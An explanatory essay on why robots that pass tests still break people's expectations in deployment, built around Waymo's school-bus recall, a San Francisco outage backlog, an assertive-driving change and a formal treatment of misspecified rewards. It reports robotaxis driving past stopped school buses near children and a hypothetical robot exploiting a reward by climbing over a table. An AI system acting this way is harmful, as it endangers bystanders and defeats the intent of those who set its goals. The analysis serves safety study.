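# Why robots that pass their tests can still disappoint people in use, and how the gap can be found and corrected

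## What does it mean for a robot to be out of line with what people expect?

Robots now work outside factories, in homes, hospitals and streets, among people who often did not ask for them. More than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have operated in private homes, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026). Several companies are also developing humanoid robots for homes. Engineers train and test such a robot before release. Deployment is the period after release, when the robot does its work among the people it affects. An expectation gap is a difference between what the robot does and what someone affected by it believed it would do, or thought it ought to do. Such gaps can appear in deployment even after a robot has passed every test, and often nothing in the machine has broken.

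Suppose a household robot tidies a kitchen without a mistake in a demonstration, putting cups in the cupboard and throwing away junk mail and an empty packet. A family then buys one. On its first evening, it tidies their kitchen just as well, but it throws away a drawing that their five-year-old left on the counter, along with the junk mail.

The robot's policy is the rule that turned what it sensed into that movement, and is usually a neural network. Developers can train a policy to copy human demonstrations, or to maximise a reward function, which is a numerical score for behaviour (here, perhaps, points for a clear counter and a penalty for broken cups). The policy works from a representation, the features of a situation that the robot can take into account. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, describe a chain in which the sensors produce observations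 o, a function φ turns them into features φ(o), and the policy π chooses an action a from those features alone, π(a | φ(o)). The reward function scores the same features. Whatever φ leaves out therefore cannot affect the action. If the robot's features amount to "paper", "loose" and "on the counter", it cannot tell the drawing from a pizza flyer, and no change to the scores will make it treat them differently. The parents' φ also includes who made an object, which matters a great deal to them.

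Bobu and colleagues think it is unreasonable to assume that the two representations will line up on their own. Designers cannot list in advance every feature someone might care about, and a network that extracts its own features needs a huge amount of varied data to find the right ones. It may also learn features that merely happened to go with the right answer. In the demonstration kitchen all loose paper was rubbish, so "loose paper" worked perfectly as a sign of rubbish, but it doesn't work in a home with a child, where loose paper may be a drawing. Such a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use is called a distribution shift. The reward function could also have been wrong from the start (a misspecified objective), and one lost drawing isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

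### Two senses of "expect"

The parents could complain that they never thought the robot would do that, or that it shouldn't have done it. The first complaint concerns a predictive expectation, a belief about what the robot will do. The second concerns a normative expectation, a view of what it ought to do. This simple sense of "normative expectation" is enough for robots. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes a similar distinction in her work on social norms, but her normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do, as *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) explains.

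A robot can violate people's predictions or their sense of what it should do without violating both. If an arm swings wide around a glass to fetch a bottle, an onlooker who expected a straight reach is surprised but has no objection. If a robot vacuum starts up outside the nursery at eight every evening, the household can predict it to the minute and still think it wrong. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024) makes the related point that most people who see a sleeping baby will fetch things quietly without being told, while a robot needs that constraint spelled out.

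People also disagree about what a robot ought to do. *More than just a Tool* (2024) studied delivery robots that help others on the street. Of its 12 participants, six were open to robots having a social role and seven wanted robots to specialise in, or at least prioritise, their functional duties, so at least one person was in both groups. Even if a delivery robot surprised all of them by stopping to help a stranger, it might bother only some.

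In practice, people often mix the two senses. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes an ingrained tendency to move from what is to what ought to be, so that people come to feel they have a right to behaviour they are used to. A promise has the same effect more quickly. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) discusses a guide robot that a visitor expects to adapt its speed. If it goes too fast, the visitor may call "Wait for me!", which is how people address someone who owes them something. Philosophers make a comparable distinction between relying and trusting. According to Annette Baier, whose view is reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner, but only trust leaves a person open to betrayal. It is doubtful that a robot can betray anyone, but a company can if it promised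 that the robot would look after the child's things.

The remedy depends on the kind of gap. A warning on the box ("discards loose paper") would close the predictive gap in the kitchen but do very little about the normative one.

### Broken parts, missing skills and misuse

Strictly speaking, a robot with a seized motor also fits the definition, but the repair is obvious. The harder cases are those in which the robot works as its makers built it. The distinction between a fault and an expectation gap can blur, however. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that hardware may wear while a user's confidence grows through uneventful use. For example, a gripper whose pads have become slightly smooth might pass its self-test but let go of a cup a moment earlier than a patient has learned to expect. The early release would be both a result of wear and an expectation gap.

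*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test for telling misalignment from a missing skill. Alignment is about whether a stakeholder thinks a robot *should* do something, not whether it *could*. A robot that cannot open a jar lacks a skill. The paper's example of a robot that cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it, because it has no sense of smell, is harder to classify. Correction cannot teach the robot to smell, but a person with no sense of smell would check the date or ask, and the family it serves may reasonably think the robot should have done the same.

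The family may also have had no idea that the skill was missing. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, explain that when people see a robot use one ability, they assume it has the others that go with that ability in humans. They may not realise that a robot able to tutor a child could fail to notice the child choking on a toy. A missing skill becomes an expectation gap when people count on it. Berzuk, Simon and Young (2025), in *Expecting the Expected*, call this mismatch between what people expect of a social robot and what it can actually do an "expectation discrepancy".

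Sinha and colleagues distinguish misalignment from deliberate misuse by the user's intent, reserving "misalignment" for behaviour that goes wrong even though the user means well. Someone who says "clean the kitchen", for example, expects without saying so that the robot will not mix bleach with ammonia. Misuse, in their account, ranges from users who make a mildly unsafe request just to see whether the robot will comply to attackers who word instructions to cause damage. Between these are everyday users who stumble on unsafe behaviour through inventive requests that the designers never anticipated. If a teenager tells the robot to toss him a kitchen knife and it does, the case is both misuse and misalignment, because he is misusing the robot a little and most parents would say it should have refused.

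### Misalignment in reasoning and in action

Many recent robots take an instruction in ordinary language and make a plan, sometimes in readable words, before they move. Sinha and colleagues use this sequence to sort misalignment by where it arises.

*Reasoning misalignment* is a fault in the robot's plan, present before the robot moves. An example is a plan that includes turning off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. *Action misalignment* is a fault in how the robot carries out a sound plan. For example, a robot plans to pick up a bag of chips but grips it too hard and crushes the chips. A test that checks only whether the robot is holding the bag could miss the problem. *Reasoning-action misalignment* is a mismatch between plan and behaviour. The plan sounds sensible but the robot does something else, or the robot does the right thing for the wrong reasons.

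In the family's kitchen, a plan that lists the drawing as waste would be an example of the first kind. A plan to save the drawing, followed by a grip that crumples it, would be the second. If the plan read "put the drawing on the fridge" and the arm dropped it in the bin, that would be the third. The right act for the wrong reason is probably the hardest to catch. For example, a robot might leave a drawing on the fridge door only because its network treats the paper as part of the door. It would pass every test until the magnet slipped. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches of this kind undermine trust and make failures hard to anticipate and debug, since the plans a supervisor reads don't show what determines the robot's actions.

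The scheme is harder to apply to policies that map camera images directly to motor commands, because they produce no written plan to compare against the movement. An observer can see that the robot did the wrong thing but can't easily tell which of the three kinds it was.

### Motion that people can read

Much of what people expect of a robot concerns how it will move next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties, predictability and legibility. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it.

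Predictable motion and legible motion can conflict. When a robot reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles standing close together, anyone who knows the target would expect a straight reach, but for the first half of the movement that reach could end at either bottle. A reach that bulges out to the right shows the target early but looks odd. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this conflict to handwriting in a diary, where friends expect the writer's everyday scrawl rather than careful lettering. The conflict disappears in some settings. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) notes that in a corridor the efficient path towards one end cannot also lead to the other, so the predictable motion is also the most legible.

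The mathematics starts from a cost function C, which stands for what the observer regards as efficient, such as a short path. The predictability of a trajectory ξ is exp(−C[ξ]), so it falls off quickly as the motion becomes more wasteful. Legibility runs the inference backwards with Bayes' rule. After seeing the motion so far, the observer gives each possible goal G a probability

P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | G) × P(G),

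and a legible trajectory is one that drives up the probability of the true goal early on.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people online, who watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot named HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Viewers rated the "predictable" path as closer to what they had imagined, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and tended to identify the target sooner from the "legible" one. Both effects were small. For HERB, the straight "predictable" path was no more expected than the curved "legible" one. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another that it would be more careful than a human, and a third that it would move one joint at a time. The fourth imagined a grasp from above, and the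 fifth a push against the other object. Five people is a tiny sample, but their answers point to a real difficulty with the formula, which needs a C for each observer when the engineer has only one. In a further experiment, exaggerating the motion helped only up to a point, beyond which viewers began to suspect that the robot was heading for neither object.

A mismatch with people's expectations largely explains why a harmless robot can still feel unsafe. Sinha and colleagues note that people can perceive a system as unsafe because they could not predict how it would respond to a command, or because its internal workings are opaque. Pagliarani and colleagues describe an assistive arm that performs its task correctly but gives no sign of whether it will hand over a cup or set it down. They add that close, rapid approaches can startle people involuntarily, and argue that a single unexplained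 lunge may outweigh many normal trials. Apparent competence can make the mismatch worse. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), which studied robots giving way to people in evacuations, a robot that withdrew into a niche in the wall left people calmer. One that moved purposefully but ignored the niche seemed to violate their expectations. The proposed explanation is that purposeful movement raises people's expectations of what the robot will do next.

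### Whose expectations, and what "after deployment" means

At least five parties can have expectations of the same robot. In the kitchen example, the parents are the owners, and the grandmother who said "tidy up" is the user. The child is a bystander, having neither bought the robot nor instructed it, but is the only one who lost anything. The operator is the company that runs and updates the robots, and it expects finished jobs and few complaints. A public authority, such as a product safety regulator, expects compliance with rules the family may never have read. Operators and authorities usually write their expectations down, but bystanders almost never get the chance to.

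People's expectations of a robot can conflict without anyone being unreasonable. In Babel (2024), 335 online participants met a delivery robot at a lift too small to share. The robot asked or ordered them to give it priority, and then either took the lift or let them go first. The robot's operator wants the parcel delivered, while the person at the lift wants to go up. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups, which seems right for robots too. A gap exists if the robot departs from the expectations of anyone it affects. Deciding that the robot should change requires a further judgement about whose expectation ought to prevail, and sometimes the person's expectation will be the mistaken one.

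Finally, "it appeared only after deployment" can mean two things. The behaviour may be new, because an update or learning on the job changed the robot's policy, or because its body wore. Or the behaviour may have been there all along, but nobody affected had seen it. The kitchen robot is an example of the second, since its policy would have binned a drawing on the day of the demonstration if one had been there. The behaviour may even have occurred during testing, in front of engineers who were used to fast approaches and didn't flinch. A tester could have found the kitchen robot's fault by putting a drawing on the counter, but no test before release can find a habit that a robot picks up from an update in its second year.

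## What happened in the best documented cases?

An update in the late summer of 2025 caused some of Waymo's robotaxis to start driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its cars had driven 100 million miles by that July. The illegal passes began in September. Every US state requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its "stop arm" (the hinged stop sign on its side) is out.

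The case is unusually well documented because it involved two federal agencies and a school district with cameras on its buses. Two other episodes from the same months, a power cut in San Francisco and a change in the cars' driving style, are less well documented. All three involve Waymo. This probably reflects where records exist more than where gaps between testing and use occur, since mistakes by home robots, such as throwing away a drawing, aren't officially reported.

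### How an update set two parts of the software against each other

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The driving software has features that keep the car from impeding "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. For instance, a robotaxi should move if it is sitting where a city bus needs to pull out. The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how another part of the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then moved the car on, as designed, while the bus's lights were still flashing.

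That feature had been in earlier releases, and Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour appeared only with this one. The software had probably long ranked "don't block the bus" above "wait for the bus", which did no harm as long as the old predictions never brought the two into conflict. A person would see at once that they can't conflict here. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a bus loading children won't leave until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals, so a waiting car has no reason to move.

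The first event that Waymo traced to this behaviour took place on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeded before the stop arm had gone back in. Nobody issued a ticket, and Waymo found the event through field monitoring, the collection and analysis of events across an operator's whole fleet. On the same date, a Waymo in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus, and the incident made the news. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. Waymo gave no location for its own first event, so it is unclear whether the two are the same.

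NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done this before. During October, Waymo's engineers were looking into a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. They found the clash between the two parts of the software and wrote a fix. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send it out as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule, and it reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, believes Waymo acted only when public pressure started. It isn't possible to tell from the dates whether he is right, because Waymo didn't say when in October its engineers diagnosed the problem. The committee decided to hurry the fix 13 days after NHTSA opened its investigation.

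On 24 November the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the report on 10 December. The report covered 3,067 vehicles and listed no collisions and 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo owned every vehicle and had updated them all before filing, so no car had to visit a workshop and no owner needed a letter. A recall of this kind is mostly a formal record of a safety defect, with a stated cause and remedy, and a regulator can use it to check what happens next.

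### What the cameras on Austin's buses recorded

The school district in Austin, Texas, had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Its bus drivers hadn't reported any problem with Waymo, and the district found out only when it searched its footage after hearing about the Atlanta case, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The search found 19 violations from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November, and the district released video of all of them, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

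Waymo's explanation doesn't obviously cover all 19 violations. The company attributed 12 citations to the behaviour in the recall, which leaves at least seven of Austin's filmed violations outside that count. These may not have drawn citations in time, or Waymo may have attributed them to something else. Fox 7 Austin's wording suggests that at least one dates from August, before most cars had the new software. Koopman raises a more serious difficulty. He writes that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed, and that at least one car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. Waymo's explanation involves a car that yields and then decides it is in the way, so it can't account for a car that never yielded. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, which fits the recall,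 but that some didn't stop at all.

Outsiders have suggested a broader cause. In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), the robotics professor Missy Cummings links the incidents to a shift towards end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate modules and explicit safety rules in between. Koopman has suggested the same cause but calls it speculation. Neither has seen Waymo's code, and the cause Waymo reported, a clash between a yielding feature and a prediction method, sounds more like a problem in a system with separate parts. However, the November release also contained what Waymo called "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so its engineers evidently saw more than one thing to improve.

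On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) puts the rate at 1.5 violations a week and reports that five occurred after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, with the student still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo's assurance was premature, but the fix itself may not have failed. The rollout ran until 17 November and the last of the 19 filmed violations was on 14 November, so all five cars could still have been running the old software.

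The district also demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined, saying when it announced the recall in December that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". He said Waymo had paid every ticket on time. But a fine changes a human driver's behaviour because the driver pays it. Here the company paid, and the cars could change only when its engineers released new software.

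### The wrong answer from Michigan

In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he told School Transportation News. The whole fleet already had the fix when those violations happened.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct one of the later cases. The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is a federal agency that investigates accidents and issues safety recommendations. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin when a westbound school bus stopped to pick up students. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in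 the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, a fourth car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and no crash occurred.

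In January, as in the autumn violations, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early, but the cause was different. In the autumn cases that Waymo described, the software treated the car as an obstruction and overrode its own decision to wait. In January, the car waited until a human assistant gave it a false answer to a factual question. The November fix changed how the software ranked two goals, so it could not prevent an assistant's mistake. Nobody has publicly explained that mistake, and the NTSB's investigation is still open. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus or too little time. It is also unclear why the software needed to ask, since the bus's red strobe lights were flashing and two stop arms were out.

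NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance in a letter dated 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. In the first item, it asked what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and by what criteria the car or the assistant may decide to go ahead.

### What the 2026 recall query does and doesn't establish

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation into Waymo's school bus incidents and opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) draws on NHTSA's notice of the query (RQ26006, 6 November). The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and placed "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished the fix. The total number of incidents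 is confidential. NHTSA will now assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency could then demand a new or wider recall.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, adds that the company promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

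The count can't show that the fix failed and the original fault is still there, and NHTSA has not said so. The incident on East Oltorf Street happened after the fix but had another cause. Cars that never slowed for the bus would also need another explanation. Waymo has kept updating its software, and a later release could have introduced a new fault, as the August one did. To show that the original cause persisted, someone would have to check each later incident for cars that moved off because the software had classified them as impeding a priority vehicle. NHTSA requested material of this kind in its letter of December 2025, including an explanation of the software's decision-making in each incident.

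The word "majority" also does not account for how long each period was. Roughly nine weeks passed between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the fix's rollout. Almost another year passed before the query, including perhaps 35 weeks of term time. If, for illustration, the fleet committed ten violations a week before the fix and three a week in term time after it, there would be 90 before and 105 after. Most of the incidents would then come after the fix, even though it had cut the weekly rate by 70 percent. The fleet was also expanding to new cities, including Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in early 2026, where its cars would face school buses they had not encountered before.

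The most useful measure is the number of violations divided by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that second number, vehicle by vehicle, in its December letter. Other denominators can mislead badly. Koopman divides Austin's 24 violations by the 200 or so Waymos in the city and gets 12 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the city's human drivers. But a taxi that works all day passes many more buses than a private car parked most of the day. His comparison may have the direction right, but it can't give the size of the difference.

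The numerator can be too low, because an incident is counted only if somebody notices it. The Verge suggests that Austin's cameras partly explain why most known cases come from there. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents around its buses, which could mean that there were none or that nobody filmed any.

Austin's own figures, at least, suggest a real improvement. The district counted 19 violations up to 14 November and 24 by the middle of January, and Pickford put the number of tickets at 25 in early March. That is about six in sixteen weeks, holidays included, compared with 1.5 a week in the autumn. Most of Austin's known cases therefore came before the end of the rollout, the reverse of what NHTSA found. NHTSA must be counting many incidents that never became Austin tickets, whether from other cities or from Waymo's own records. Because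 incidents don't always lead to tickets, Waymo's statement about citations is weaker than it sounds. The first event in the recall report produced no citation, and the months since March include a summer holiday. Still, on streets where every school bus carries a camera, a spring and an autumn with no tickets would be some evidence of improvement.

Whoever has to prevent the next violation needs to know which part of the system made the car pass the bus. The cause doesn't matter very much to a parent at the bus stop, because the car has violated a normative expectation (and a law) either way.

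### Cars that waited for permission in the dark

Three weeks before the East Oltorf Street incident, remote assistance had gone wrong in another way. On 20 December 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymos stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, in some places blocking one another, and the company eventually suspended its service there.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo explains that a car may still ask a human to confirm that its choice is safe. The company introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and says that they worked well in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Requests spiked, a backlog built up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they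 added to the traffic jams.

Waymo gave no figures for staff or waiting times, but invented ones show why a backlog can appear so abruptly. Suppose five assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. If the fleet sends eight a minute, there is hardly any wait. If it sends 15, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front, even though no individual car or answer has become worse. On a normal day, a small staff can serve a large fleet because cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

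The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo had explained the jams, and later added the company's account. Smith offered three guesses. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless links. The assistants might have been able to reach the cars but had no recommendation that the cars' software would accept. Or the system for sorting and assigning requests might have handled overload badly, which can produce "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage alone. Waymo's explanation fits the third guess best. Smith also noted that when robotaxis block each other, somebody has to free them in the right order, which is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately.

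Waymo describes its system as "Level 4" on the standard industry scale, which means that within its operating area the car has to handle failures and come to a safe stop without human help. Smith says a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice when a human driver wouldn't. The overload was also foreseeable. Smith and a colleague had called for emergency planning that allowed for "overwhelmed remote assistants", and a federal advisory committee had recommended plans for emergencies of this sort in late 2024.

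People on the scene can sometimes move a single stuck car. The Texas Tribune reported that on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. Local emergency officials said the car had not significantly hindered the response. But police already directing traffic by hand across a blacked-out city can't move every stuck car.

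Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", improve its emergency procedures, and give first responders more training. Sending the outage information seems sensible, but it weakens a safeguard, because the cars requested confirmation in case they misjudged a dark intersection. Waymo has not published how often an assistant's answer changed what a car did. If the answer was almost always "go ahead", the requests did much more harm than good. The school-bus case shows that an assistant can also turn a correct stop into a violation.

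### From too polite to too pushy

By the time of the power cut, Waymo had already started making its cars more decisive in ordinary traffic. For years the cars had given way more than human drivers in San Francisco did, and people complained. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes cars that waited at stop signs for everyone else to go. One regular passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, wouldn't take a Waymo downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture.

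Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that road rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so a person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will usually cross the line to get around it, as Waymos now do.

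Jeffries was pleased. She now rides downtown and thinks the cars handle as well as an Uber driver or better, though she sometimes thinks, "Ooh that was really close". Marc Schreiber was less happy. He was walking through a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, and the car began to accelerate as soon as he was clear of it. "I was taken off guard," he said, and he guessed correctly that Waymo had changed the programming. Another driver, Sophia Yen, saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. Cossette Drossler doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but she doesn't trust it to judge when a rolling stop is safe, though she makes rolling stops herself.

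This evidence is much weaker than the school-bus record because it consists of a newspaper's interviews and a company's confirmation that it changed something, with no count of close passes before and after. Some of the incidents in the article may have nothing to do with the change. In September, for example, San Bruno police stopped a Waymo for a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign, and the turn may simply have been a mistake. Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual cases. The Verge's headline story also connects the assertive style with the school-bus violations. The timing fits, but Waymo's recall report dates the feature that made cars move out of a bus's way to before the August release, and nobody outside the company knows whether the new prediction method was part of the same effort.

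The interviews still illustrate the problem. Schreiber had learned from the old cars what a Waymo would do at a crosswalk, and had come to prefer it. After the update, the cars no longer did what he expected, and he thought they behaved worse. Nobody had asked for his opinion, and he had no app for giving a poor rating.

### What each repair can reach

The school-bus recall concerned two pieces of software that each did its job but went wrong in combination. Waymo had a similar problem the following year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Developers can fix such a clash by changing which goal takes precedence, but only once they have found it. Until then, they can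 keep the robot out of the situation. Waymo told NHTSA that it had restricted freeway driving until it identified the causes. Austin's schools had asked for much the same step but had not got it.

The rule that a car should ask for help when in doubt made sense for a small fleet, but it failed during the power cut, when many cars in a large fleet needed help at once. There may have been no clash to find in this case, and inspecting one car, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the problem. To find it, somebody had to compare the number of requests a bad day could produce with the number of people on shift, and repeat the calculation as the fleet grew.

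The change in driving style is harder to call a fault. Waymo wanted to satisfy passengers and the drivers stuck behind its cars, and seems to have largely succeeded, partly by making things worse for pedestrians. Better engineering can reduce that problem, for instance by having the car wait longer at crosswalks and drive more assertively elsewhere. But when Schreiber has just cleared the bumper and Jeffries is late, waiting an extra second helps him and delays her further, so someone at Waymo has to decide whose interest comes first.

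## How can an objective that looks right to its author produce unwanted behaviour?

Waymo's school-bus recall came from two goals that clashed. A single goal can also cause trouble if its author is mistaken about what the robot can do. Suppose a user wants a household robot to fetch a cup from the far side of a table. The user gives it 10 points for fetching the cup and takes off one point per step so that it doesn't dawdle. The user believes the robot can't climb, but it can, so it takes the shortest route, over the table and among the dinner plates.

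Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, propose definitions that make it possible to say exactly what went wrong here.

### States, actions and occupancy

The definitions use the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps. It has a set of states (such as "beside the table, no cup"), a set of actions, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a) gives points for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later points count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point one step from now is worth 0.9, and a point two steps from now is worth 0.81. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted points, and more than one policy can be optimal.

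The occupancy frequency x(s, a) measures how often a policy takes action a in state s, discounting later visits in the same way. Adding x(s, a) over all actions gives x(s), the occupancy of the state. If x(s) is zero, the robot never visits that state. A policy's total score is the sum of x(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancies get the same score from any reward function R(s, a).

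Mechergui and Sreedharan describe occupancy as a number between 0 and 1, but their equation can give values above 1. The occupancies it produces add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, so a robot that never leaves the kitchen has a kitchen occupancy of 10. Multiplying every occupancy by 1 − γ brings the total back to 1, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) define occupancy that way in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The error doesn't affect rules such as "never" and "at least once", which depend only on whether an occupancy is zero, because scaling doesn't change that. It would matter for a rule such as "spend at most half your time in the kitchen".

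### What the user wants and what the user writes

In these definitions, an *expectation set* lists what the user wants. Each entry requires the occupancy of certain states to equal, exceed or stay below a given number. The cup user's set has two entries, which require the occupancy of "holding the cup" to be above zero and that of "on the table" to equal zero. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume that anyone has such a list in mind.

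The user also has a model of the robot and its surroundings, which may differ from the robot's own model, and guesses about which policies the robot might choose. A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the user thinks the robot might choose would, in the user's model, meet every expectation. A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks at least one expectation. An *expectation-aligned* policy meets every expectation in the robot's model. The expectations describe what the robot should do, while the user's model and guesses are used to predict what it will do, and a wrong prediction can make an inadequate reward function look adequate.

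The route over the table takes 3 steps and the route around it takes 7. Without discounting, they score 10 − 3 = 7 and 10 − 7 = 3. The user's model includes only the longer route, which scores higher than standing still, so the reward is human-sufficient. In the robot's model, climbing over the table scores four points more than walking around it, so the reward is misspecified. An expectation-aligned policy was available, since the robot could have walked around.

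A 5-point penalty for standing on the table would have prevented the climb by cutting its score to 2. But the penalty would have changed nothing in the user's model, and people rarely forbid what they believe can't happen, so the user had no reason to think of it. Mechergui and Sreedharan use a robot jumping onto a table as an example of a state that a user might leave out for this reason.

The definitions also cover a user who has a perfectly accurate model but overlooks a path or misjudges a probability. They don't cover a bug in the reward function's code, which is a more ordinary mistake.

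### Two switches

In the cup example, one reward function (with the table penalty) satisfies the user in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan's first theorem shows that sometimes no such function exists. Their proof uses a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more in either. A human supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up which switch leads to which state.

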